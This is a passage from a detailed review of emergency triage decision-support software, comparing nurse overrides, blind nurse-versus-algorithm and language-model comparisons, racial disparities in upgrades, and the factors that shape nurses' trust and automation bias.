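The paper's abstract gives an override rate of approximately 10%, but only the study nurses changed levels that often. The nurses running the queue changed about one level in 45, close to the rate in Taiwan and far below the 15% that Johns Hopkins reported for TriageGO. The difference from TriageGO may be partly because nurses trained in a scale usually reach the level its rules would give, whereas TriageGO makes its own estimate of risk.

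Dong and colleagues asked the study nurses why they had overridden the program so much more often than the duty nurses. One suggested explanation was that duty nurses in an overcrowded department might be unwilling to spend time on an override. Another was that the only two study nurses may have become unusually confident with the program. The first explanation matters for any tool that requires a reason for each change, because the effort of giving one may discourage nurses from making overrides they believe are right.

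The study also shows that much of the nurses' judgement is not recorded as overrides. The published kappa values and the number of patients at each level imply that the two nurses gave the same final level to only about 53% of patients in the first phase and 60% in the second, which leaves roughly 460 disagreements. Even if each of the 121 overrides caused a disagreement, both nurses accepted the program's suggestion in the other 340 or so. They received different suggestions in those cases because they had entered different information.

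Some of those differences arise because pain and heart rate change within minutes, and because patients often tell the second person something they forgot to tell the first. But the nurse also chooses which complaint to select and which findings to enter, and those choices can determine the level before the program suggests one. The study nurses made far more downward overrides than the duty nurses but still placed 55% more patients in high acuity, so the program must have suggested more urgent levels to them. The duty nurses may have entered fewer worrying findings because they were in a hurry or already had a level in mind. The 2.2% override rate therefore doesn't mean that nurses left the rest of the decisions to the software.

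### Ontario's province-wide version

Ontario later built its own program, eCTAS, on the eTRIAGE model. McLeod (2020), in *Evaluation of the Implementation of a Real Time Electronic Triage Decision-Support Tool*, traces it to a 2010 official audit, which found that nurses were under-triaging 38% of emergency patients in the province. By February 2020, 115 departments were using eCTAS, more than 90% of the total. The nurse chooses one of 169 complaints and then selects from a list of modifiers for that complaint, such as breathing difficulty or a bleeding disorder.

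The Ontario research compares final triage levels before and after the program was introduced, so it measures nurses and software together and can't isolate the overrides. McLeod, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of triage scores by presenting complaint pre- and post-implementation*, cite their earlier observations of 1,491 patients in seven departments. Over-triage fell from 12.0% to 5.1% and under-triage from 12.6% to 2.2%, while the median assessment took 35 seconds longer. After the change, 7.3% of patients had a final level that was wrong by the study's standard. A harmful override would leave a wrong final level, so such overrides affected at most that share of patients.

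Because the standard is correct use of CTAS, the improvement shows that nurses followed the scale more closely, but not that sicker patients were seen sooner. In a separate analysis of 354,176 visits, McLeod found that triage levels shifted from higher to lower acuity after the program was introduced, probably because of it. She found only low-quality evidence on admissions, waiting times and patients who left without seeing a doctor, and it suggested little or no effect.

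The main study looked at whether 35 departments used the levels the same way for 16 common complaints. Consistency improved for six of them, including fever and shortness of breath. For most complaints, departments where nurses entered modifiers more often also had levels closer to the average for all departments. The correlation was very strong for shortness of breath and fever but absent for chest pain. Nurses entered a modifier for only 61% of patients with vertigo, which suggests that for the rest the program had little information beyond the complaint. As at the hospital with eTRIAGE, the information nurses enter seems to matter at least as much as whether they accept the program's suggestion.

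### A French tool that may allow only upward changes

The children's hospital in Nice uses a program called pediaTRI. The nurse first checks whether the child is in critical condition or belongs to a high-risk group, such as newborns or children with weakened immunity. If not, the nurse ticks every complaint that applies. Each complaint has an acuity level, which risk factors and abnormal vital signs can change, and the most severe item determines the child's overall level.

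Tran, Valo and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of the Computerized Pediatric Triage Tool, pediaTRI*, give two different accounts of what a nurse can do when a level seems wrong. According to the methods section, the nurse can change it after consulting a physician, but according to the discussion, the nurse can raise it but not lower it. They report no override rate. If the second account is right, any such rate would include only upward overrides, so it would not show whether nurses thought the tool's levels were too high or too low.

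If nurses could only raise pediaTRI's levels, they would be unable to correct most of its errors, because the tool seems to err mostly towards urgency. Tran and colleagues compared its levels for 100,506 children with an early warning score based on behaviour, circulation and breathing. By that standard, pediaTRI over-triaged 15.0% of the children and under-triaged 0.5%.

Some of this over-triage is deliberate, and some of it isn't really an error. The tool rated 85% of newborns as high acuity because newborns can deteriorate fast and the hospital doesn't want them to wait. Fewer than 1% of them had a high warning score. The warning score also doesn't take the complaint into account. Among 146 children with poisoning, pediaTRI rated 44.5% as high acuity, while none had a high warning score. A child who has just swallowed something dangerous may look well for an hour, so here the tool's ratings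 were more sensible than the standard used to judge them. A ban on downgrading protects children like these from a nurse who is reassured too easily, but when the child is a crying toddler with a bruise, it only makes other patients wait longer.

### Overrides run against a tool's usual error

Nurses override suggestions that look wrong to them, so if a tool's visible errors are mostly in one direction, most overrides will be in the other. In Taiwan, a fixed limit caused many healthy toddlers to be rated too urgent, and 96% of overrides lowered the urgency. Liu and colleagues cite similar results from a Japanese hospital, where Takahashi and colleagues studied 37,961 children and found that triage levels matched admission rates better after experienced nurses had adjusted them.

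The evidence doesn't fit well with another possible explanation, that nurses in crowded departments simply prefer less urgent levels. Such a preference should have produced downward overrides for patients of all ages, but in Taiwan they nearly disappear after the age of six. The duty nurses in Canada worked in a crowded department, yet they made 14 upward and 10 downward overrides, which is consistent with both directions being equally likely.

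The Canadian overrides were also spread across many complaints, and no single rule accounted for them. The study nurses lowered the recommended level more often than they raised it (70 to 27), so eTRIAGE may have over-triaged adults slightly. But the nurses sometimes saw patients who were already in the fast-track area, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge could have biased them towards a less urgent level.

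The errors a tool usually makes can change when the guidelines change. Staff guidance from Southern Health, a Canadian health authority, covers a period when new CTAS criteria had come out but the software didn't yet include them. Nurses who wanted to apply a new criterion had to override the program and give their rationale. During such a period, the direction of overrides depends on whether the new criteria are stricter or more lenient than the old ones, and a rise in the override rate is a sign that nurses are keeping up with the guidelines.

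The Taiwanese scale may err in the opposite direction with injured adults. In *Use of Reverse Shock Index Multiplied by Simplified Motor Score*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a score on 11,760 adults in a Taipei hospital's registry of trauma inpatients. The score is systolic blood pressure divided by heart rate, multiplied by 1, 2 or 3 depending on how well the patient responds to commands or pain. A patient who follows commands and has a systolic blood pressure of 105 and a heart rate of 120 scores 2.6. Neither reading crosses a TTAS limit, but together they may mean the patient is bleeding internally.

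About one in eight level-3 patients scored below 4, and 3.3% of them died, about the same as the average for levels 1 and 2. Among the other level-3 patients, 0.5% died. If nurses always corrected the tool's errors, they would have moved many of the low-scoring patients to a more urgent level. The registry probably contains the levels nurses finally recorded, in which case nurses assessed these patients and left them at level 3. A nurse can easily discount a toddler's racing heart because she can see him crying, but two readings that are each only slightly abnormal give her much less reason to doubt the program.

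## How nurses and algorithms differ when nurses cannot see the algorithm

In a blind comparison, a nurse and an algorithm assess the same patient, and the nurse never sees the algorithm's recommendation. These studies therefore can't measure overrides, but they show how much nurses and algorithms disagree when the recommendation can't influence the nurse. This provides the baseline needed to interpret agreement rates when nurses do see the recommendation. Blind comparisons also give a cleaner test of whether the nurse or the algorithm better predicts patient outcomes. However, the algorithm's recommendation may still reflect the nurse's judgement, because most of these algorithms use what the nurse typed as input.

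### ESI rules applied to 1.38 million visits

The largest comparison covers 1.38 million visits to four emergency departments. Romero Milà and colleagues (2026) compared the nurse's ESI level for each visit with the level assigned by a program that applies the ESI rules. Nurses had given level 3 to about half of the patients the program put at level 2.

Some of that gap probably arises because ESI is hard to turn into fixed rules. For some findings, such as a fast heart rate or a high pain score, nurses following the handbook only have to consider level 2, but a program must either assign it or not. A program that always assigns it will raise some patients who would stay at level 3 under the handbook.

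Admission rates suggest that the program's extra level-2 patients were not all false alarms. Patients were admitted more often when the program rated them more urgent than the nurse did, and less often when it rated them less urgent. The program's level therefore carried some information that the nurse's level lacked, but the nurse's level may also have carried information that the program's lacked. A direct test would compare patients whom the program put at level 2 and the nurse at level 3 with patients whom the nurse put at level 2 and the program at level 3, to see which group needed more care and so whose level-2 ratings better identified urgent patients.

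In Taiwan, where nurses could see the program's suggestion, they rejected only 18% of its level-2 ratings for injured children. The display may not explain the gap between this and the American figure of a half, because the Taiwanese program used another scale on very different patients. It also based its level on a complaint and findings that the nurse had just selected, so the two would have agreed fairly often anyway. The American figure fits better with KATE's 2020 validation, in which nurses working without alerts gave level 2 to only 41% of the patients whom expert clinicians placed there. Without alerts, nurses seem to assign level 2 less often than they would if they followed the written rules.

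### Who gets raised from level 3 to level 2

Romero Milà and colleagues also examined whether nurses departed from the rules equally often across racial and ethnic groups. Among patients the program rated level 3, they matched Hispanic and Black patients with similar White patients and compared how often nurses had put each group at level 2 instead. Nurses raised Hispanic patients to level 2 less often than matched White patients at all four departments, and Black patients less often at three of the four.

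Researchers usually express such gaps as odds ratios. In a hypothetical example, nurses raise the acuity level of 100 of 1,000 White patients and 80 of 1,000 matched Hispanic patients. The odds of a raise are 100/900 for White patients and 80/920 for Hispanic patients, so the odds ratio for Hispanic patients relative to White patients is 0.78. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

The finding matters for overrides because a nurse also raises a patient from level 3 to level 2 when she overrides a tool upward. The rules don't require this change, so she uses her own judgement. If nurses raise White patients more often, two similar patients could end up at different levels even when the tool recommends the same level for both.

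Whether that would happen depends partly on the display. If nurses saw a recommended level 3, they might leave more patients of every group at that level, and the gap would shrink because they would upgrade fewer patients. The gap might instead widen if nurses had to enter a reason for every change, because they might make the effort only for patients who press their case well, which is harder to do through an interpreter. Nobody at the four departments saw a recommendation, so their data can't show which effect would occur.

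Matching also doesn't remove every difference between patients, because it uses only what is in the record, and nurses often raise a patient's acuity level because of something they see and don't write down. If the matched White patients looked sicker at triage, some of the gap would reflect sound triage. The comparison may also miss part of the problem. A nurse who takes a patient's pain less seriously may record fewer worrying findings, and the program would then rate that patient lower too, so the case would not appear as a missed upgrade.

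A gap in upgrades also does not show which group the nurses triaged wrongly. They may have missed sick Hispanic and Black patients, or upgraded White patients who could safely have waited. Outcomes could help distinguish these explanations, but admission is an uneven measure of need. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025), an analysis of 339,400 emergency visits by children, found that Hispanic and Black children were less likely to be admitted even at the same triage level. If a hospital admits some groups less readily, a study that uses admission to measure need will understate how many patients in those groups nurses should have upgraded.

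An experiment can avoid the problem of unrecorded severity by keeping the illness the same. For *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026), researchers filmed four triage cases three times each, with a White, a Black and a Hispanic actor as the patient, and randomly assigned each nurse one version of each case. The 191 nurses who responded completed 721 cases. By the ESI handbook's answers, they under-triaged 24% of the Hispanic patients, 22% of the Black patients and 18% of the White patients.

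Those raw differences could easily be chance (p = 0.48). After adjustment for the actor's sex and for differences between cases, nurses and hospitals, the odds of under-triage were 1.68 times as high for Hispanic patients as for White patients (95% confidence interval 1.002 to 2.82), and 1.53 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (0.91 to 2.56). Only the Hispanic result is statistically significant, but the two estimates are so close that they are little evidence that nurses treat Hispanic and Black patients differently.

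The nurses also rated 37% of the Hispanic patients as very likely to be admitted, compared with 48% of the Black and 49% of the White patients. This suggests that they saw the same scripted illness as milder in the Hispanic actors. But casting could explain some of the gap, because with only four cases, one actor who looked less unwell than the others could produce a difference unrelated to race. Also, only 24% of the invited nurses took part.

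Nurses' discretionary upgrades probably involve some bias, given the evidence and the higher risk of under-triage for Black patients at Kaiser. It is much less certain how large that bias is and how much of it would carry over when nurses override a level they can see.

### Predicting admission at Mount Sinai

In September and October 2024, triage nurses at six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York answered an extra question about whether the patient would be admitted. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 574 nurses on 46,912 visits with the predictions of a machine-learning model trained on about 1.8 million earlier visits.

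Nurses in the Mount Sinai study could not see the model's predictions. At the end of triage, they recorded yes or no for whether they expected the patient to be admitted. The model ran offline and did not influence triage decisions or bed assignments, according to DHInsights' *AI outperforms nurses at predicting ER admissions in Mount Sinai study* (2025).

The model produces a probability, so its score depends on the cut-off above which it counts as predicting admission:

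| | Nurses | Model, 30% cut-off | Model, 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients predicted to be admitted | 24.2% | 22.7% | 11.4% |
| Admitted patients identified | 64.8% | 70.8% | 45.3% |
| Predictions of admission that were right | 52.2% | 60.6% | 77.1% |
| All predictions that were right | 81.6% | 85.4% | 86.7% |

The headline comparison, 85.4% for the algorithm and 81.6% for the nurses, comes from the accuracy figures in the bottom row, which are the least useful. About 19% of these patients were admitted, so predicting that no patient would be admitted would have been right for 80.6% of them. The nurses' accuracy was only slightly higher, but that comparison is unfair to them because the blanket prediction identifies none of the patients who were admitted. Accuracy is also hard to compare between hospitals. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions*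 (Armstrong, 2025) reports 85.8% accuracy for nurses in a community department, but high accuracy is easier to reach at a hospital that admits fewer patients.

The first two columns allow a fairer comparison because the nurses and the model flagged similar numbers of patients. At the 30% cut-off, the model flagged about 700 fewer patients than the nurses did, yet identified about 540 more of those who were admitted.

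However, the model's inputs included the ESI level the nurse had assigned and the text of her triage notes, along with age, vital signs, medical history and earlier visits. The ESI level was one of the three strongest single predictors. The text-only part of the model reached a C-statistic of 0.86, compared with 0.89 for the full model. So the study compares a nurse's quick yes or no with the prediction of a model that combines her written assessment and the patient's history.

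### Did the nurse's prediction add anything?

Nover and colleagues found that adding the nurse's answer to the model did not improve its accuracy, which was 86.2% with the answer and 86.7% without it. Many clinicians believe that nurses notice things the record lacks, such as a grey face or a relative's alarm. If so, the nurse's answer should have improved the model.

The method of combining the model's and the nurse's predictions was crude. The model's prediction counted as a vote for admission if its probability was above 50%, the nurse's answer counted as another vote, and the combination predicted admission if more than half of the votes were in favour. If the model and the nurse had one vote each, both had to predict admission, so the nurse could veto an admission that the model predicted but could not add one that it had missed.

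Such a rule can fail to improve accuracy even when nurses know something useful. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of admission, and it is right on average, so 30 are admitted. The nurses predict admission for 40 patients, of whom 18 are admitted (45%), and no admission for the other 60, of whom 12 are admitted (20%). The nurses have sorted these patients better than the model did. But the model's 30% counts as a no for every patient, so the nurses' predictions of admission have no effect.

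A better test would add the nurse's answer to the model's inputs and learn its weight from the training data. It would also help to ask nurses how sure they were, because the Mount Sinai nurses could only tick yes or no, which made confident answers indistinguishable from guesses. Nover and colleagues cite a study by Cameron and colleagues (2017) in which nurses did worse overall than a simple scoring tool but better than it when they were confident. Cameron and colleagues proposed using the tool by default and letting nurses overrule it when they felt certain.

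At Yale, nurses who often agreed with TriageGO generally outperformed the algorithm alone, which also suggests that some nurses have knowledge worth adding. Still, the Mount Sinai result is a warning that a nurse's opinion doesn't automatically improve a good model. Much of what a nurse notices may already be in the notes the model uses, and an override based on the same facts would count them twice.

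### Why admission is not urgency

Even a perfect forecast of admission would not show a nurse whom to see first. *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* points out that ESI is designed mainly to prioritise care, not to predict where the patient will go afterwards. A patient with low blood sugar may need treatment at once and still go home the same day. A woman with an infected leg may need several days of intravenous antibiotics but may safely wait an hour for the first dose.

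Admission and acuity often did not match in Mount Sinai's records. Among visits since 2019, half of the admitted patients for whom the paper gives a triage level had been at level 3, while 61% of level-2 patients and 35% of level-1 patients were not admitted. A tool that moved everyone likely to be admitted into the high band would put many people there who need a bed but not a doctor within minutes.

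Admission also depends on rules that have little to do with illness. Mount Sinai's emergency departments run their own observation units, and the study did not count a stay there as an admission, so a nurse who correctly predicted that a patient with chest pain would stay overnight could be marked wrong. The model could learn from 1.8 million visits which patients the hospital usually admits and which it observes. Some of its advantage may come from these patterns, which help with planning beds but give a triage nurse no reason to change a patient's acuity level.

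### Which way language models disagree

Several recent blind comparisons use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which can read a triage note and assign an acuity level. These models tend to rate patients as more urgent than nurses do, though the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers set up the models.

In an early and extreme example, Ben Haim, Saban and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage*, gave GPT-4, a model now long outdated, the records of 100 consecutive patients at an Israeli hospital. It put 58 of them at level 2, where the original triage nurses had put 4. Three senior nurses and a physician, who read the same records without knowing the original levels, put between 14 and 19 patients at level 2. Since they also rated more patients urgent than the original nurses had, some of the gap between those nurses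 and GPT-4 may come from reading about patients rather than seeing them. The original nurses may have been reassured by what they saw, or they may have used level 3 out of habit, since they gave it to 91 of the 100.

Halıcı, Cesur and Çelik (2026), in *Subgroup Differences in Agreement Between an Algorithm Guided Large Language Model*, tested ChatGPT on 1,960 adult visits in Türkiye. They gave it the local five-level triage rules and one line per patient listing age, sex, complaint, other illnesses and vital signs. It matched the nurses' level for 71.3% of patients, assigned a more urgent level for 18.9% and a less urgent one for 9.8%. If the nurses had seen these levels and kept their own, about two thirds of their overrides would have been to a less urgent level.

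Despite that overall lean, the model gave less urgent ratings to 37% of the patients whom routine triage had placed in the two most urgent categories. Less urgent ratings were also more common for older people, people with diabetes and injured patients. Serious illness often causes few obvious symptoms in older people and people with diabetes, so a model given only a one-line summary is unlikely to detect it. However, Halıcı and colleagues had no data on patient outcomes, so the nurses may have been wrong rather than the model.

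*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models with nurses on 16,107 German visits and found weighted kappas from 0.18 to 0.75. The best result came from instructions that led the model through ESI step by step. When the researchers repeated the same cases, the answers varied substantially in 23% of them, so whether a nurse's level counts as an override could depend on which run she saw.

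### Scoring the disagreements in Hong Kong

*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) is a blind comparison of a language model and nurses on 236 visits to a Hong Kong hospital, scored against what happened to the patients. For each patient, the system looked up relevant parts of the local triage guidelines and similar cases among 3,000 past visits, then gave them to the language model DeepSeek-V3 along with the nurse's notes. By the standard of senior nurses, the model over-triaged 28.8% of patients without these materials and 12.7% with them. Under-triage stayed below 2% in both versions. These results suggest that developers can reduce a model's tendency to over-triage.

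Waiting times at this hospital differ most between categories 3 and 4. Patients in category 3 typically wait about 32 minutes, and those in categories 4 and 5 about four hours. Wong and Wong classed 130 of the 226 patients with known outcomes as high-severity, meaning that they had signs of life-threatening illness, needed substantial treatment or were admitted. The nurses put 117 of these 130 patients in category 3 or a more urgent one, and the system put 124 there.

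The published test results and error scores make it possible to work out how the two disagreed at this border. They placed 204 of the 226 patients on the same side of it. The other 22 divide as follows:

| | High-severity patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| System more urgent than the nurse | 7 | 8 |
| System less urgent than the nurse | 0 | 7 |

The system rated patients as more urgent than the nurses did about twice as often as it rated them less urgent. Outcomes supported all of its less urgent ratings and about half of its more urgent ones. Following the system in all 22 disagreements would have moved seven ill patients out of the four-hour queue and added a net eight people to the faster queue.

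These are small numbers from one hospital. The nurse's rating might also have influenced who received the treatments and beds that counted as signs of high severity, which would, if anything, have favoured the nurse. The system had the advantage of processing her finished notes without time pressure.

Wong and Wong propose running the system in the background and alerting a senior nurse only to disagreements that may be dangerous, such as possible under-triage. The senior nurse could then confirm the patient's level or raise it. At this border, the design would have produced 15 alerts, 7 of them for high-severity patients, so a senior nurse would have been right to reject about half. The seven patients whom the original nurses had rated too urgent would have kept those ratings.

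## Why nurses accept or override a recommendation

When a nurse disagrees with the acuity level an algorithm shows her, she has to decide whether to override it, which may mean entering a reason and answering for the result. TriageGO's and KATE's developers have both used nurses' written reasons to improve their software, but neither team appears to have published a count of them. Interviews are therefore the main source on why nurses override machine-learning tools.

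### The reasons nurses give

In interviews, nurses stress that a patient can look sicker than the entered data suggest. Sophia Henry, the triage coordinator at Johns Hopkins, said in *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System* that the tool might rate someone "a rock-solid 4" when nurses can see that the patient is sicker. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies medical algorithms at Berkeley, said in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that doctors and nurses notice how patients walk and answer questions, and that little of this gets into the record.

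Nurses' impressions of patients can be informative. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four hospital wards scored their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of every shift. Across 3,185 patients, their scores predicted deterioration within 24 hours. But a nurse's worry partly reflects the same vital signs that a model uses, and ward nurses often know their patients better than a triage nurse can after a few minutes. At Mount Sinai, adding the triage nurse's prediction of admission did not improve a model that already used the nurse's notes, although the method of combining them was crude.

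The only large count of reasons, from the rule-based software in Taiwan, shows the opposite pattern. Nurses there overrode the software mostly because injured children looked better than their vital signs suggested. The software's trouble with crying toddlers explains most of this. Nurses may also find it more natural to tell an interviewer about catching a sick patient than about moving a well one down.

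Nurses may also override a recommendation because data are missing or mistyped. According to TechTarget, KATE can use a patient's medical record only if the hospital already has one. A first-time visitor may tell the nurse about a transplant or a blood disorder that the software can't find elsewhere. Correcting a typing error is better than overriding the level, because an override would leave the wrong number in the chart for the next clinician. If the correction changes the recommendation, the nurse can accept it, and the override rate won't include the error she caught.

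Nurses sometimes override a recommendation because it doesn't fit local practice. The Canadian nurses at Southern Health had to override their software to apply criteria that it didn't yet contain. Scott Levin, who co-developed the Johns Hopkins tool, said that its algorithm probably wouldn't work unchanged in another department. Johns Hopkins Hospital sees many patients with substance use, social and psychological problems, and Howard County General Hospital sees a different mix. Training a separate model for each hospital, as TriageGO's developers do, should make these overrides rarer, but it can't help when a hospital changes its rules after the period covered by the training data.

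Local practice can also be a bad reason to override a recommendation. A nurse might lower the acuity level because the department is full or to get a patient into a faster area, but the level is meant to reflect how urgently the patient needs care.

### Resistance and trust at Johns Hopkins

Henry and her colleagues were slow to accept the tool. At Johns Hopkins, becoming a triage nurse was a mark of great clinical skill, and they worried that the software would make triage nurses unnecessary. "I was very resistant to starting this, and I love it now," Henry said after using it for about a year.

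The hospital introduced the tool gradually, starting with five or six triage nurses who tried it and gave feedback. Levin then came to triage meetings to explain how it worked. The nurses concluded early on that the tool worked best with a skilled clinician, and being able to change the recommended level eased some of their worry about being replaced.

The nurses also became more comfortable with level 5, which they had rarely used under ESI. Their confidence may be justified, since Hinson reports no increase in risk for the larger low-acuity group. But a nurse may also find it easier to assign the least urgent level when the software has suggested it first, because the decision no longer feels like hers alone. Nurses would describe their comfort in much the same way in either case, so their accounts do little to show which explanation is right.

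The article quotes only two of the hospital's nurses, Henry and the clinical software manager, Heather Gardner. Both were more involved in introducing the tool than most of their colleagues. The article doesn't include anyone who still disliked the tool.

Nurses' early resistance to a new tool can be justified. Scientific American describes a wearable sensor at UC Davis Health in California that alerted nurses to changes in vital signs. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, asked beforehand how it would work on different body types and how fast nurses had to respond, and felt that managers saw her as resistant to technology. She found the alerts vague and said that nurses noticed the sickest patients' problems sooner than the device did. The hospital dropped it after about a year, saying the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitors.

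### What makes accepting easier

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion without enough independent checking. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, an article on who should pay when medical AI causes harm, distinguishes errors of commission, in which the clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. TriageGO shows a level for every patient, so the main danger is commission. With KATE, a nurse might also make an error of omission by taking the absence of an alert as confirmation that her level is right.

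The same article lists high workload, complex tasks and limited time among conditions that make automation bias more likely, and triage often involves all three. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study in China, reports that nurses have three to five minutes for each patient. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), who studied automation bias among pathology experts, suggest that time pressure may worsen the bias by straining the attention people need for checking. Accepting a level also takes less work than overriding it wherever an override requires a written reason.

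An explanation can make a recommendation more persuasive without making it more reliable. Suppose the tool recommends level 3 and cites normal oxygen saturation and no serious past illness. The nurse can confirm both facts, but she can't easily tell whether the model gave them too much weight or whether a fact it lacks matters more. Tools that write fluent text may be even more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that confident language increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

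Fear of blame can make nurses more or less likely to accept a recommendation. If a nurse overrides a correct recommendation and the patient gets worse, there is a record that she rejected the right answer, whereas if she accepts a wrong one, she can at least point out that she followed the software. On this reasoning, accepting is safer for her even when she has doubts. But nurses also worry about being held responsible for the software's mistakes, which is a reason not to rely on it. The nurses in the Chinese interviews had only a vague idea of their own responsibilities when AI was involved.

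Colleagues can add to the pressure to accept a recommendation. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman with very low blood pressure who set off a sepsis alert in the emergency department. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, realised that her kidneys were failing and that the fluid could end up in her lungs, and refused. The charge nurse insisted, citing the alert, until a doctor stepped in and ordered a drug to raise the blood pressure instead. The alert concerned treatment rather than a triage level, and the hospital would not comment on the case, but Hart's account shows that a nurse with formal authority to override a recommendation may still need some courage to do so.

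Nurses' past experience with a tool also affects whether they accept its recommendations. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimated that about half the alerts from his hospital's monitoring team were false, and said his colleagues had trouble trusting them. A single dramatic success can make nurses trust a tool more.

### The patient who had a seizure

Ken Shanahan of UMass Memorial told TechTarget that in the first few weeks with KATE, a nurse disagreed with the tool about how serious a patient's condition was. About 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure, and the nurse concluded that KATE must have detected something she had missed. Shanahan said the staff were convinced by the tool at that point.

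The story is second-hand, and Shanahan didn't give the two levels, the reason for the alert or the cause of the seizure. If the reason was a history of epilepsy or a recent head injury, the seizure is good evidence that the alert was right. If it was a slightly fast heart rate, the seizure may have been a coincidence. It is also unclear whether a more urgent level would have made a difference. A doctor might have seen the patient within 20 minutes and given medicine in time to prevent the seizure, or it might have happened anyway, though in a bed with staff nearby.

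Even if KATE was right, nurses hear about a very unrepresentative sample of cases. Suppose nurses reject 100 alerts calling for a more urgent level and are right about 90 of them. Those 90 patients wait, see a doctor and mostly go home, and nobody mentions them again. Of the other ten, perhaps one collapses in the waiting room. The staff will remember that rejected alert but none of the 90 that the nurses were right to reject.

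Wrongly accepted alerts are just as easy to forget. If a nurse moves a patient up unnecessarily, that patient gets a bed early and turns out to be fine. Another patient waits longer, but nobody is likely to trace that wait back to the alert.

Some correct overrides become stories. A nurse may raise a patient from level 3 to level 2 shortly before the patient's heart stops, or refuse an order as Hart did. Even then, people have to imagine the harm the nurse prevented. Hart believed the fluids could have been life-threatening, but the woman never received them, so nobody can be sure. Managers who support a tool and nurses who distrust it can therefore each collect true stories for their side, but the stories can't show how often the tool or the nurses are right. Reviewing a random sample of overrides, including the uneventful ones, would show this.

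### A promise at UMass and a survey in Shanghai

According to management's account in TechTarget, experienced nurses at UMass Memorial had worried about errors in KATE and about their own liability. Hospital leaders say they worked with the Massachusetts Nurses Association and the local union's bargaining committee, and assured them that nurses would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding KATE.

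A hospital's promise that nurses won't get in trouble for overriding a recommendation addresses the fear most likely to discourage overrides. The hospital can decide not to discipline a nurse, but it can't stop a patient from suing or a licensing board from investigating. It's also unclear what counts as trouble, so a nurse who has to attend extra training because she overrides too often might reasonably think the hospital has broken its promise.

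Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, studied how such fears relate to nurses' willingness to use AI triage. Nine emergency departments in Shanghai were piloting the same system, which recommends one of four acuity levels that the nurse can accept or override. Between June and August 2025, the researchers sent a questionnaire to all 196 eligible triage nurses, and 162 gave usable answers. Every respondent had used the system for at least three months.

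In the questionnaire, nurses rated three statements on each of six topics from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One topic was psychological safety, which meant feeling able to use, question or report concerns about the AI's recommendations without fear of blame. Another was perceived risk, which covered clinical errors, unclear law and professional accountability. The other four were how well the system fitted the nurses' work, how understandable its reasons were, their attitude to using it, and their intention to keep using it.

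| Association | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the work and attitude | 0.48 | 0.39 to 0.57 |
| Psychological safety and attitude | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| Understandable reasons and attitude | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.48 |
| Attitude and intention to use | 0.63 | 0.53 to 0.71 |

The coefficients are in standard deviations. Among nurses who gave the same answers on fit and reasons, those who scored one standard deviation higher on psychological safety tended to have attitude scores 0.40 standard deviations higher.

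The same nurses answered all the questions at the same time, but general contentment probably doesn't fully explain their high marks. It should have raised the scores for psychological safety, fit and understandable reasons together, and those scores were almost unrelated to one another. The survey can't show whether feeling safe led nurses to like the system or liking it led them to feel safer.

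Perceived risk, meaning worry about errors and liability, had almost no direct relation to nurses' attitudes toward the system or their intention to keep using it. A good attitude seemed to be linked to this intention a little less strongly among nurses who saw more risk, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.255 to 0.021) included zero.

Nearly all the variation in psychological safety was between individual nurses rather than between the nine hospitals. Perhaps the pilot hospitals all handled the introduction similarly, or perhaps a nurse's sense of safety depends more on her own experience and immediate colleagues than on hospital policy. If the second explanation is right, a general promise like the one at UMass may achieve less than its makers hope.

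The survey measured intention to use the system, not how often nurses override it. A nurse who feels safe to disagree may be more willing to use the tool and also override it more often. Jiang and colleagues suggest considering legal or workplace protection for nurses who follow hospital protocol in good faith when the AI turns out to be wrong. Protection that covered only nurses who accept the recommendation would give them a new reason not to override it, so it would need to cover good-faith overrides as well.

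### Experiments with wrong advice

No experiment appears to have tested automation bias directly in triage nurses by showing them a mixture of correct and incorrect recommended levels and counting how often they followed each. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, simulated how nurses rely on AI but had to base the simulation on experiments in which members of the public predicted the outcomes of speed dates. Tajima writes that testing nurses' actual behaviour "remains an essential next step".

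*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) describes the most closely related large experiment. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assess ten patients from past intensive care records. Participants saw vital signs and laboratory results and rated their concern from 0 to 10. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction that the patient would need emergency care, AI notes highlighting relevant data, both, or neither.

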